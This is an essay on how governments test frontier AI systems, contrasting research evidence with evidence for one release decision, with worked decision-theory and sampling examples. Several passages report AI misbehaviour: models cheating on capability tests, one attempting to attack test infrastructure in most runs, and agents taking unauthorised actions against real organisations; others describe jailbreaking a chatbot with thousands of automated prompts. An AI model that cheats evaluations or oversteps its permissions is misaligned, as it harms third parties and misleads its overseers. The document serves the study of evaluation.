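# Research Evidence and Deployment-Specific Evidence in Government Evaluation of AI Systems

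## Who tests AI systems for governments, and which decisions depend on the results?

Governments test AI systems both to learn things that hold across many systems and to inform a decision about one system by a given date. A handful of public bodies do this testing, mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and a much smaller centre inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The American centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became CAISSI.

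Evaluating AI to answer a general research question is very different from evaluating a system for a specific deployment. In the summer of 2025, a research group tested whether AI helps novices do biology laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a biology laboratory, half with the internet alone and half with the internet and the leading AI models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. A year after the trial, OpenAI had to judge whether it could release one model, GPT-6 Astra, in the coming weeks with the refusals, filters and monitoring tools it had just strengthened. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that it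 could, with the most advanced cybersecurity functions open at first only to a small group of testers.

Hong and colleagues produced research evidence, which means findings that others can check and that are meant to hold beyond the systems and settings studied. OpenAI needed deployment-specific evidence, which means findings about a named system, in a stated configuration and setting, gathered for a release or deployment decision. A release decision is about whether to make a model available, to whom, and with which safeguards. A deployment decision is about whether an organisation will use an AI system for a particular task.

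The two kinds of evidence differ more in their purpose than in their method or who does the testing. Hong and colleagues also had to use particular products, the mid-2025 models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, but they treated them as representative of what AI of that period could do for a beginner. Whether their result holds for later models, other tasks or more practised users is a question of external validity, which is how far a finding holds outside the conditions of the study. OpenAI could mostly set that question aside because it needed its findings to be right about Astra.

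### What an evaluation is

Governments use "evaluation" to mean a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-related properties. In practice, testers give the system tasks under set conditions and score the results. The score depends on both the system and elicitation, the effort (prompts, tools, computing budget, further training) that testers put into getting a model to show what it can do. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that testers put too little effort into elicitation. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation done before a model is made available.

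The simplest test is a fixed set of questions with automatic marking, which testers can run on every new model to compare scores. Biology has several such sets, and by 2025 frontier models beat experts on some of them. Yet the same generation of models gave little help to the novices doing laboratory work. Hong and colleagues point out that the question sets cover factual knowledge and short tasks on a screen, but leave out manual skill and weeks of troubleshooting. This is a failure of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Material from any automatic test may also have leaked into a model's training data. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

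An agent task is closer to real work. The model gets a goal, a computer and a harness, which is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a demanding example. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to gain administrative control of the research division's systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did this in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

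UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of what the models can do, since they might do better with more money or a better harness. But the findings do not set a floor on the danger to a real company, because the simulated network had no human defenders and a fault in its router let the models skip a stage of the attack.

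In expert red teaming, specialists probe a system much as an adversary would and follow up whatever looks promising. OpenAI had experts work with Astra against a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and the model found previously unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. Red teaming can reveal things that no fixed test covers, but it is hard to repeat because the results depend heavily on who the experts are and how long they have.

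An uplift study is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI system. The laboratory trial is an especially rigorous example, with random assignment, assessors who did not know which group a participant belonged to, and an analysis plan filed before anyone saw the results. It took 39 sessions of four hours each, and only nine people finished the core sequence, four with AI and five without. On one task, growing cells in culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore almost rules out a large effect of those models on those people, but a modest effect remains possible.

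Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person, while agent tasks measure what it can do alone, though the two are easily confused. In Zero Energy the model worked alone, and UK AISI did not measure how much it could help a human attacker. A model might be mediocre at hacking on its own but excellent at teaching people to hack, or the reverse.

In the last form of testing, testers try to get around safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its collection of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in twelve got past Astra's refusals, leaving the outer filters to catch it. These rates are for OpenAI's own collection, and a determined attacker will write new prompts. OpenAI also tested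 for harm without a malicious user by setting very hard tasks in which the model could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

Capability tests usually work best with a model's safeguards off, but evaluators need them on to test the safeguards themselves. NIST said in its May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so that its evaluators can see the full extent of a dangerous ability. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs the results of both kinds of test for the version that will be released.

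### Four decisions and who makes them

Evidence from a government's tests can feed at least four decisions, and in each of them somebody different has the last word.

In Britain and the United States, the developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI judged Astra under its own Preparedness Framework, which sets in advance the levels of ability, called capability thresholds, at which stronger precautions are due. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI wrote that threshold, concluded that Astra had crossed it, delayed parts of the work, and then concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. A government institute can contribute to such a judgement. UK AISI writes on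 its website that early access to models lets it support companies' "safety-related decisions". However, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to compel access and relies on developers' goodwill. The developer therefore also decides whether the government can test a model before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that this goodwill might be ending.

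Governments also use test results to decide on early access and precautions. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a classified assessment of the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), one contributor objects that the same official writes and applies the standard, with no outside expert who could catch a mistake. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, explains that even a model that meets the standard needs no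 permit, because the order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance.

Test results can also lead governments to ask for precautions from organisations that have nothing to do with the model. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to disconnect systems from the internet if they do not need to be connected, fix flaws within hours and rehearse their response to an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The advice and the caveat are consistent, because good security advice is worth following on much weaker evidence than anyone would want before a step such as blocking a product.

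The European Union's AI Office is a regulator with enforcement powers, unlike UK AISI and the American centre. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site from around the time of the May 2024 Seoul summit, contrasts it with the other new bodies because it can request information from model providers and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act. A test result used for enforcement has to support a finding against a company that will probably dispute it. American regulators may come to use evaluations too. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan tells them to explore doing so when they apply existing law to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

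Finally, when a hospital, ministry or tax office wants to use an AI system, that body or its superiors decide whether to deploy it. They need to know whether the system does the specific task well enough with that body's staff and records. Frontier testing provides little evidence of this. However, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions that CAISI began work on ways of evaluating AI systems with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. Deployment decisions may also depend on factors other than test results. In spring 2026 the US government planned to phase out Anthropic's tools over six months. According to Tom's Hardware, the dispute behind this was over the company's refusal to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and had nothing to do with how well the tools performed.

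### What the UK said its institute was for

The British government created the first of these institutes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out its role in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament in November of that year. The department gave the institute three functions: to develop and conduct evaluations of advanced AI systems, to drive foundational research on AI safety, and to help information pass between governments, companies, academics and the public. The institute was therefore responsible for both research and the testing of particular models from the start. The department remained responsible for finding new uses of AI in the public sector.

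The department said the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any particular AI system "safe", and would not be responsible for release decisions. Under the department's definition, an evaluation does not pass or fail a system or set conditions for its deployment. This position has barely changed since. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), posted on 12 October, UK AISI repeated that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

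The institute had decent reasons not to pass or fail models. The department conceded that evaluations might miss the upper limits of a model's abilities and might not establish that its safeguards work, and evaluators should not certify a model as safe when they cannot measure its safety. The institute also depended on voluntary access, so failing a model would have been awkward.

The department was much vaguer about what a test is for if it cannot end in a verdict. It expected progress in evaluation to allow "better informed decision-making by governments and companies" and to provide early warning of the worst risks. It also wanted to improve the science of evaluation and share the results widely. These aims are sensible, but they call for different tests. To help a company decide on a release, the institute should examine the version that will ship, including its safeguards, and report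 before the launch date, privately if necessary. A minister who wants early warning is better served by a test with the safeguards off, since the worry is what models of this strength could do in the wrong hands. Scientists would want the same test run on many models over years, with published methods.

Zero Energy shows what happens when a test's purpose is loosely defined. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and stated that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment, although testing named models can look like gathering evidence for a release decision. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports. The test was a very good warning to the owners of British networks but incomplete evidence on whether GPT-6.2 Astra should have gone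 on sale, though nobody had promised otherwise. Such results can later serve a third purpose, as when UK AISI pooled two years of tests of single models into general findings about the pace of progress for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

It is unclear whether one piece of testing can do all these jobs well. The answer depends on how evidence for a general finding differs from evidence for a decision about one system, and how far either can replace the other. It makes sense to ask whether one public institute should produce both kinds of evidence only after settling those two points.

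## How does evidence for a general finding differ from evidence for one decision?

Statisticians and social scientists debated this difference long before governments tested AI systems. The American statistician John Tukey described it in a 1955 dinner talk, which the journal *Technometrics* published in 1960 as *Conclusions vs Decisions*. For Tukey, to make a decision is to "act for the present as if" something were true. *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (Lakens, 2022) explains that people can do this while very unsure of the truth, or with no data at all. They can even act on two incompatible assumptions at once, such as by booking a holiday three months ahead and buying life insurance in case they die tomorrow.

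A conclusion is a statement that scientists accept until unusually strong evidence turns up against it. They reach it without considering the consequences of any particular action, and others build on it, so the error rate has to be low. A decision does not need such a low error rate. Lakens imagines a researcher who runs a first study with a 20% chance of missing a real effect, finds nothing and drops the idea. That is sensible for someone with plenty of other ideas, but the study would be a poor basis for telling others that the effect does not exist.

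Tukey also remarks that it helps a scientist little to know what another scientist, with different evidence and in a different situation, decided to do (quoted in Esarey, 2013, *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*). The same is true of AI releases. OpenAI's judgement that it could release Astra depended on that model's safeguards and limits on access. Another developer with an equally capable model cannot rely on that judgement, though it could use a well-supported finding about which filters stop which attacks.

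In *Research for Tomorrow's Schools*, Cronbach and Suppes (1969) made a similar distinction based on who asks the question. In a decision-oriented study, an administrator or policymaker wants information and commissions an investigator to get it. In a conclusion-oriented study, investigators follow their own hunches, usually towards a general question, and the administrator can at most interest them in a problem.

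Glass (2024), in *The Wisdom of Scientific Inquiry on Education*, written in 1970, adds that an evaluator can find out how well something works without knowing why. A tribal shaman may be effective for the wrong reasons, and a turbine car may fail even though its design agrees with physics. Similarly, UK AISI could establish that Astra takes over a simulated network without a theory of how the model acquired the skill. A researcher would want that theory because it would help predict which other models have the skill.

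### Two designs for the same treatment

The purpose of a study can change its design even when the treatment stays the same. In *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, Schwartz and Lellouch (1967) imagined a drug that might make tumours more sensitive to radiotherapy, and that patients must take for 30 days before radiotherapy starts. Researchers testing the drug must decide when the comparison group, which does not get it, should start radiotherapy.

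To understand the drug's effect, researchers should make the comparison group wait 30 days too, so that the drug is the only difference between the groups. Schwartz and Lellouch called this an explanatory trial. In a pragmatic trial, which is meant to help choose a treatment, the comparison group should start at once, as it would under a doctor who did not use the drug. The drug group could then do worse even if the drug worked as hoped, because the delay could do more harm than the drug did good.

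AI developers face the same choice. Suppose a new training method makes a model refuse more harmful requests but slows it down, so the developer plans to drop one of the outer filters to save time. A researcher who wants to know whether the training works should compare the old and new models under identical conditions, with no filters on either. A developer deciding which model to sell should compare the old one with all its filters against the new one with a filter missing. Even if the new model does better in the first comparison, it could do worse in the second because it has one fewer filter.

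Schwartz and Lellouch also argued that the two purposes call for different standards of proof. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* (Zwarenstein, 2016) revisits this largely forgotten part of their paper. An explanatory trial guards against both declaring a difference where there is none and missing a real one. Someone choosing between two treatments need not worry about the first mistake, because patients do no worse with either treatment if both are equally good. They only need to avoid recommending the worse treatment, and a trial designed for that can have fewer than half the usual number of patients. The same argument applies to a developer who must choose between two equally priced filters by Friday, but not to one deciding whether to release a model, because wrongly releasing it and wrongly withholding it have very different consequences.

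Pragmatic trials can still be large and rigorous. Zwarenstein compares two 1986 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in heart attack patients. ISAM, the more explanatory trial, had about 1,700 patients in specialist hospitals, excluded anyone over 75 and took only patients who arrived within six hours. It found no statistically significant difference in deaths, and its report focused on chemical measures of damage to the heart muscle. GISSI, the more pragmatic trial, enrolled 11,806 patients in over 90% of Italy's coronary care units, with few exclusions and minimal paperwork. After 21 days, 10.7% of those on the drug had died, compared with 13% of the others. GISSI could be that large because it was simple, and it measured what doctors and patients cared about. Sets of biology questions for AI models have the same weakness as ISAM's chemical measures, because they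 don't directly measure the outcomes people care about.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to American regulators, Sheila Jasanoff contrasted research science with regulatory science. University scientists publish for their peers and can usually wait for more data, while scientists who work for regulators have legal deadlines, answer to legislators and courts, and often write studies that no journal publishes. A regulator who waits for more data is still making a decision, because the product stays on or off the market in the meantime.

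Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie point out in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) that a trial can show that a policy worked in one place without showing that it will work where an official plans to use it. For example, a nutrition programme that taught mothers how to feed their children better did well in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu but had disappointing results in Bangladesh, where in many households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law controlled how the family shared the food. The Indian result was sound, but it depended on mothers having control over food that many in Bangladesh lacked. AI test results can similarly fail to carry over when the model or the harness changes.

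For government testing of AI, the differences look roughly like this:

| | Research evidence | Deployment-specific evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do AI models help novices do laboratory work? | Can OpenAI release Astra in the coming weeks? |
| Object studied | Mid-2025 models, as examples of their generation | One version of Astra, with its refusals, filters and monitoring |
| Sampling | Enough people, tasks and models to represent a wider class | Many runs of one system, on the tasks that could do most harm |
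| Standard of proof | A low error rate, such as 5%, whoever uses the result | Whatever the costs of the two possible mistakes justify |
| Deadline | Usually flexible: the laboratory trial ran in 2025 and its report came out in 2026 | A launch date, or the 30 days of early access in Executive Order 14409 |
| Audience | Anyone, including people who want to check the work | The developer or a minister, perhaps in confidence |
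| Shelf life | Years, if later models behave similarly | Until someone changes the model, its safeguards or its tools |

### What a test is worth to one decision

To illustrate the standard of proof with numbers, suppose a developer must either release or withhold a model that may have a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks. Releasing a model with the ability does 100 units of harm. Withholding any model does 4 units of harm, because customers go without it. Releasing a model without the ability does no harm. Before any testing, the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has the ability.

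*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) describes the usual rule for such choices, which is to take the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability that the model has the ability, the expected loss from releasing it is 100 × p and the loss from withholding it is 4. The developer should withhold the model whenever p is above 4%. At 5%, for example, releasing it has an expected loss of 5, while withholding it loses 4.

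Now suppose a test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that do not. Imagine 1,000 models like this one. Fifty have the ability, and the test detects 40 of them and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 harmless models. A developer who withholds every flagged model withholds 135, for a loss of 540, and releases 10 dangerous ones, for a loss of 1,000. The total loss is 1,540, so the test cuts the expected loss per model from 4 to 1.54.

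| Policy, for 1,000 models | Models withheld | Dangerous models released | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 50 | 5.00 |
| Withhold everything | 1,000 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Follow a test with 80% sensitivity | 135 | 10 | 1.54 |
| Follow a test with 40% sensitivity | 115 | 30 | 3.46 |
| Follow a test with 20% sensitivity | 105 | 40 | 4.42 |
| Follow a perfect test | 50 | 0 | 0.20 |

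Only 40 of the 135 flagged models have the dangerous ability, so a flagged model has about a 30% chance of having it. No journal should accept the claim that a model is dangerous on that evidence, but the developer should still withhold the model because 30% is far above 4%. A model that passes has a 1.2% chance of having the ability, which is low enough to release it but does not prove it harmless.

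At 40% sensitivity the test helps much less, reducing the expected loss only to 3.46. A model that passes still has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous, just under the limit. Below about 29% sensitivity, a sensible developer would ignore the test, because even a model that passed would be too risky to release. Trusting a test with 20% sensitivity would lead to an expected loss of 4.42 per model, which is worse than withholding every model without testing.

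This is why a method can be good on average and nearly useless for the decision at hand. A published sensitivity of 80% might come from a method that catches 90% of familiar dangerous models, which make up four-fifths of the sample, and 40% of unfamiliar ones. A developer whose new model is unfamiliar gets a test worth 0.54, not the 2.46 that the published average implies. A model might be unfamiliar because it needs more time than the method allows. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed many hours to solve Zero Energy, so a test that stopped every run after an hour would probably have recorded only failures.

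A test's value also depends on the prior chance that the model has the ability. Suppose a small model has only a 0.5% chance of having it, and the developer uses the good test, with 80% sensitivity. If the test flags the model, the chance rises to 3.9%, still below the limit. The developer should release the model whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision, even though it is as accurate as before.

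Jeffrey notes that many statisticians saw no reasonable grounds, in many cases, for assigning probabilities like the developer's 5%. He discusses an alternative by the statistician Abraham Wald, which does without such probabilities and picks the policy whose worst case is least bad. In this example, if the model is dangerous, following the good test loses 23.2 on average, while withholding everything never loses more than 4. Under Wald's rule, the developer would therefore withhold every model forever unless the test is perfect. Jeffrey calls the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", and a rough guess at the prior seems better.

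The example also leaves out any option between full release and withholding. Jeffrey compares such choices to skating on a frozen lake, where one cannot arrange to fall only part of the way in, but developers can often release a model to a limited group. Suppose that doing so costs 1 in lost business, plus another 10 if the model is dangerous. The expected loss is then 1.5 with no test at all, slightly lower than when the good test is used to decide between full release and withholding. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a government should sometimes put its effort into making limited release possible rather than into developing a more accurate test.

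### What it means when a model never succeeds

Evaluators often have to interpret results in which a model failed every run. If the model has a probability p of succeeding in one run, the probability that it fails all n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which (1 − p)^n equals 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten runs, the bound is about 26%. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time could fail ten times in a row, so ten failures are weak evidence that it cannot do the task. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 runs without a success, and getting it below 1% takes 299. OpenAI's finding that Astra never tried to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure would be much stronger evidence after 300 tests than after ten.

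Even a 5% bound may offer little reassurance, because an attacker who can try 59 times, with a 5% chance each time, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators can often afford the runs. At $168 each, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $10,000, and they could be done in parallel.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. If one fault in the harness blocks the model every time, the evaluator learns no more from ten failures than from one. If the runs cover different tasks, the bound applies to the average over the kind of tasks sampled, and only if the evaluator drew the tasks more or less at random. The bound also assumes that the scorer recognises every success. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound; calculating that would require a prior, as in the release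 example.

A larger assumption is that later use will resemble the test. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) separates studies that count what is in a fixed collection from studies that guide action on a process. A buyer pricing a stock of goods needs the first kind, while someone testing a drug or a variety of wheat to improve future results needs the second. A release decision also needs the second kind, because it depends on what the model will do for other people, with other tools and bigger budgets. More runs of the same test cannot settle that, so the evaluator also needs some reason to think that the test conditions were at least as favourable to the model as those an attacker could arrange.

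For a general research finding, the unit of sampling is the model rather than the run. Ten thousand runs of one model can measure that model's success rate precisely, but they are still a sample of one for any claim about models in general. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 5% of some class of models have an ability, a researcher would have to draw 59 models at random from the class and find the ability in none of them. There are currently hardly that many frontier models, and many of them are closely related.

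### How much evidence is enough?

In the release example, the right amount of evidence depended on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is true of all science. No evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to judge when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it, and that should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk.

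Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, since they can report how probable it is and let somebody else decide what to do. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the same problem arises again.

Jeffrey disagreed. He thought the scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities, although he admitted that this position was not fully satisfactory. Suppose a sample of polio vaccine is free of live virus. Whether that is enough to accept that the whole batch is safe depends on whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, and the hypothesis does not specify which. The problem is greater for a general scientific law, because people will rely on it in countless choices with different stakes. There is no single answer to how bad it would be to be wrong about the law, so a scientist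 could not take this into account even if she wanted to.

Jeffrey's point applies well to research evidence, because Hong and colleagues could not know whether a biology teacher, a model developer or a defence ministry would use their trial, and so had no particular loss to weigh. Using a conventional error rate is a reasonable response. Esarey suggests defining a conclusion as a hypothesis that an overwhelming majority of scientists would accept on the available evidence, and he and Nathan Danneman propose measuring how far people with different standards would agree. On this view, a strict standard is useful in research because it satisfies users with very different stakes.

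Deployment-specific evidence is closer to Rudner's examples of the drug and the belt buckles, because it concerns one model and one decision, and somebody can at least try to estimate how serious a mistake would be. Should the evaluator make that estimate, or only report the probability?

Rudner's reply to the objection seems too quick, since an evaluator can give a range and explain where it came from without relying much on any exact figure. A better reply is that evaluators make choices long before they have a probability to report, such as how many hours to spend on elicitation, whether half an attack counts as a success, and when to stop looking. An evaluator who stops early will miss dangerous models more often, and one who counts every partial success will raise more false alarms. It is hard to say how much of either is acceptable without some idea of which mistake is worse, so that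 judgment affects the evidence even if the final report contains only percentages.

Philosophers have not settled the argument. According to *Inductive Risk*, an overview of the debate, Heather Douglas holds that social values belong in the ideal of scientific reasoning as well as in its practice. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen replies that she and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. He also defends Isaac Levi's objection that deciding what to believe is separate from deciding how to act, and that only action requires value judgements.

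A government institute does not need to settle this dispute. Everyone in it agrees that the decision to release or withhold a system depends on the consequences, and the institute can leave that decision to whoever is responsible for it, much as a 1983 American report on risk assessment recommended for regulators. But the institute should be open about its own choices, since Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they were making. Its test reports should give the number of runs, the effort spent on elicitation, the definition of success and the best estimate of how often the method misses a danger. A minister who worries more about missed dangers than the evaluators did can then give less weight to a test that found none.

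### Where the distinction blurs

These older distinctions do not match exactly. A pragmatic trial informs a choice, but the choice covers a whole class of patients, and GISSI's result may well have changed practice around the world. By the definitions used here, GISSI produced research evidence, even though its design suited a practical decision. The trial could serve both purposes because streptokinase stayed the same drug. AI developers replace their models every few months, so an equally practical test of one model goes out of date much sooner.

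The best test for a decision may also resemble an explanatory trial, which is run in ideal conditions. *Making trials matter* contrasts whether an intervention can work in those conditions with whether it works in normal practice. A doctor needs to know whether a medicine works in normal practice, but a government assessing a dangerous ability may care more about ideal conditions, because a single well-equipped attacker could be enough to cause serious harm. UK AISI tested Astra in such conditions by turning the safeguards off, and an attacker might create the same conditions by stealing the model or breaking through its protections.

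Schwartz and Lellouch acknowledged that most real problems have both explanatory and pragmatic elements. *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials*, an article in the James Lind Library, describes a tool that places a trial between the two extremes on ten features, such as who may take part and how closely researchers follow the participants. It also suggests a simple solution to the radiotherapy problem: a trial with three groups, in which one gets the drug, one waits without it and one starts radiotherapy at once. AI evaluators could often do something similar by running the same tasks twice, first with a model's safeguards off to compare it with other models, and then with them on to inform the release decision.

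Researchers make decisions too. Lakens would prefer to build only on established findings, but often has to rely on a result that may be wrong, because nobody has the resources to confirm everything first. Esarey adds that the statistical procedures behind a conclusion and a decision can be mathematically identical, and that someone must decide which procedure to use for drawing conclusions. Similarly, an institute choosing a test for next year's models wants lasting knowledge, but has to commit to a method now without being sure it is the right one.

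Decisions also depend on research. Glass gives the example of a health course that leads teenagers to smoke less. An evaluator can measure the drop in smoking, but it counts as a success only because years of medical research linked smoking to disease. The 80% sensitivity in the release example also has to come from research. A developer cannot learn it by testing only the model it wants to release, because it does not yet know whether that model has the ability. Somebody has to try the method on many other models whose abilities are already known.

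## How does a government institute test one model before its release?

An institute can test a new model with methods it has already tried on familiar ones. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 blog post, explains how it does this. The institute considered the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe, but thought they could check a company's claims and help the company fix weak safeguards.

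### From a feared harm to a test

Testing starts with a risk model, an account of how an AI system could lead to harm. For example, an unskilled criminal might use the system to take over a small company's network and demand a ransom. The risk model has to cover who the attacker is, what stops them today and which of those obstacles the AI would remove. UK AISI argued that nobody can turn test results into an assessment of risk without a risk model. Risk models often include highly sensitive information about real attackers, which is one reason for a government to be involved.

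The same AI system can need more than one risk model. OpenAI wanted safeguards against malicious people using GPT-6 Astra for attacks and against Astra taking unauthorised actions by itself. Testers study misuse by telling a model to attack something and seeing how far it gets. To study unauthorised action, they give it a task with limits and check whether it stays within them.

The evaluators then need a capability threshold for each risk model. UK AISI planned to attach a set of tests to each threshold and decide beforehand which results would count as crossing it. Once the results are known, people who want the model released have a reason to dispute the threshold. In 2024 the institute had only begun this work, and two years later OpenAI applied its own threshold to Astra.

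The tests have to fit the risk model. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should sound like one, and UK AISI suggested taking them from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. The tests also have to cover every relevant skill. The institute found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, evaluators use a proxy, a safer task that should call for the same skills, and work with experts to check that it does.

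The different kinds of test support each other. UK AISI used automated question sets mainly to find subjects that deserved a closer look, and warned against basing strong claims on automated tests alone. Expert red teamers can examine a subject more closely, but they usually try each scenario only once. Uplift studies are too slow for most subjects, but they help evaluators work out which scores on a quick test should cause concern. Evaluators can then track those scores from model to model.

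Much of the work has to happen before the model arrives. In a process it calls preregistration, UK AISI writes up and reviews each experiment in advance, along with a draft report and the kind of headline claim it expects to make. It leaves only details such as the final prompts and tool settings until it has the model. Preparation can take far longer than testing. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

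### Access and elicitation

UK AISI asks developers for both the version of a model they plan to release and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It wants to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off, train the model further and talk to the engineers who know it best. It also seeks guarantees that the developer will not log its prompts, since a developer with a copy of the test could train the next model on it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute's researchers do not learn how developers train their leading models. They may therefore find it hard to tell whether a model has already seen similar tasks.

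Testing time may also be short, because the final version may not be ready until shortly before launch. In 2024, UK AISI was considering whether to do most of its testing on a similar earlier version, but it had not yet worked out how similar that version needed to be. Its later tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed how much can change between versions.

During elicitation, testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, get past refusals and build software that gives the model tools. They may also train the model on similar tasks. They aim to match what a determined attacker could achieve, and UK AISI admitted that it had a long way to go. Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, they may find prompts that work only on those tasks. The institute therefore uses one set of tasks for tuning and another for scoring.

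Testing without safeguards has its own risks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and open internet access. In July 2026 the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed, which the institute considers a possible cause.

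Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute later ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This is safer, but the model then lacks the internet access that a real attacker would have.

### Comparisons, safeguards and the report

UK AISI interprets a score by comparing it with the performance of people or earlier models on the same tasks. Fair comparisons are hard to make. If testers spend two weeks tuning the tools for a new model but spent only two days on its predecessor, some of the improvement they measure will come from the extra tuning.

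The institute also breaks some hard tasks into steps and counts how many the model completes. If no model can finish a task, a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how close the newest one came.

A successful result can also mislead, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A scorer that checks only whether the answer is right will count cheating as success, so someone has to examine how the model reached its answer.

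Testers also try to get past the safeguards. The Star describes a session in which four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The institute's red team also took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Measuring this time helps a developer consider which attackers would give up sooner.

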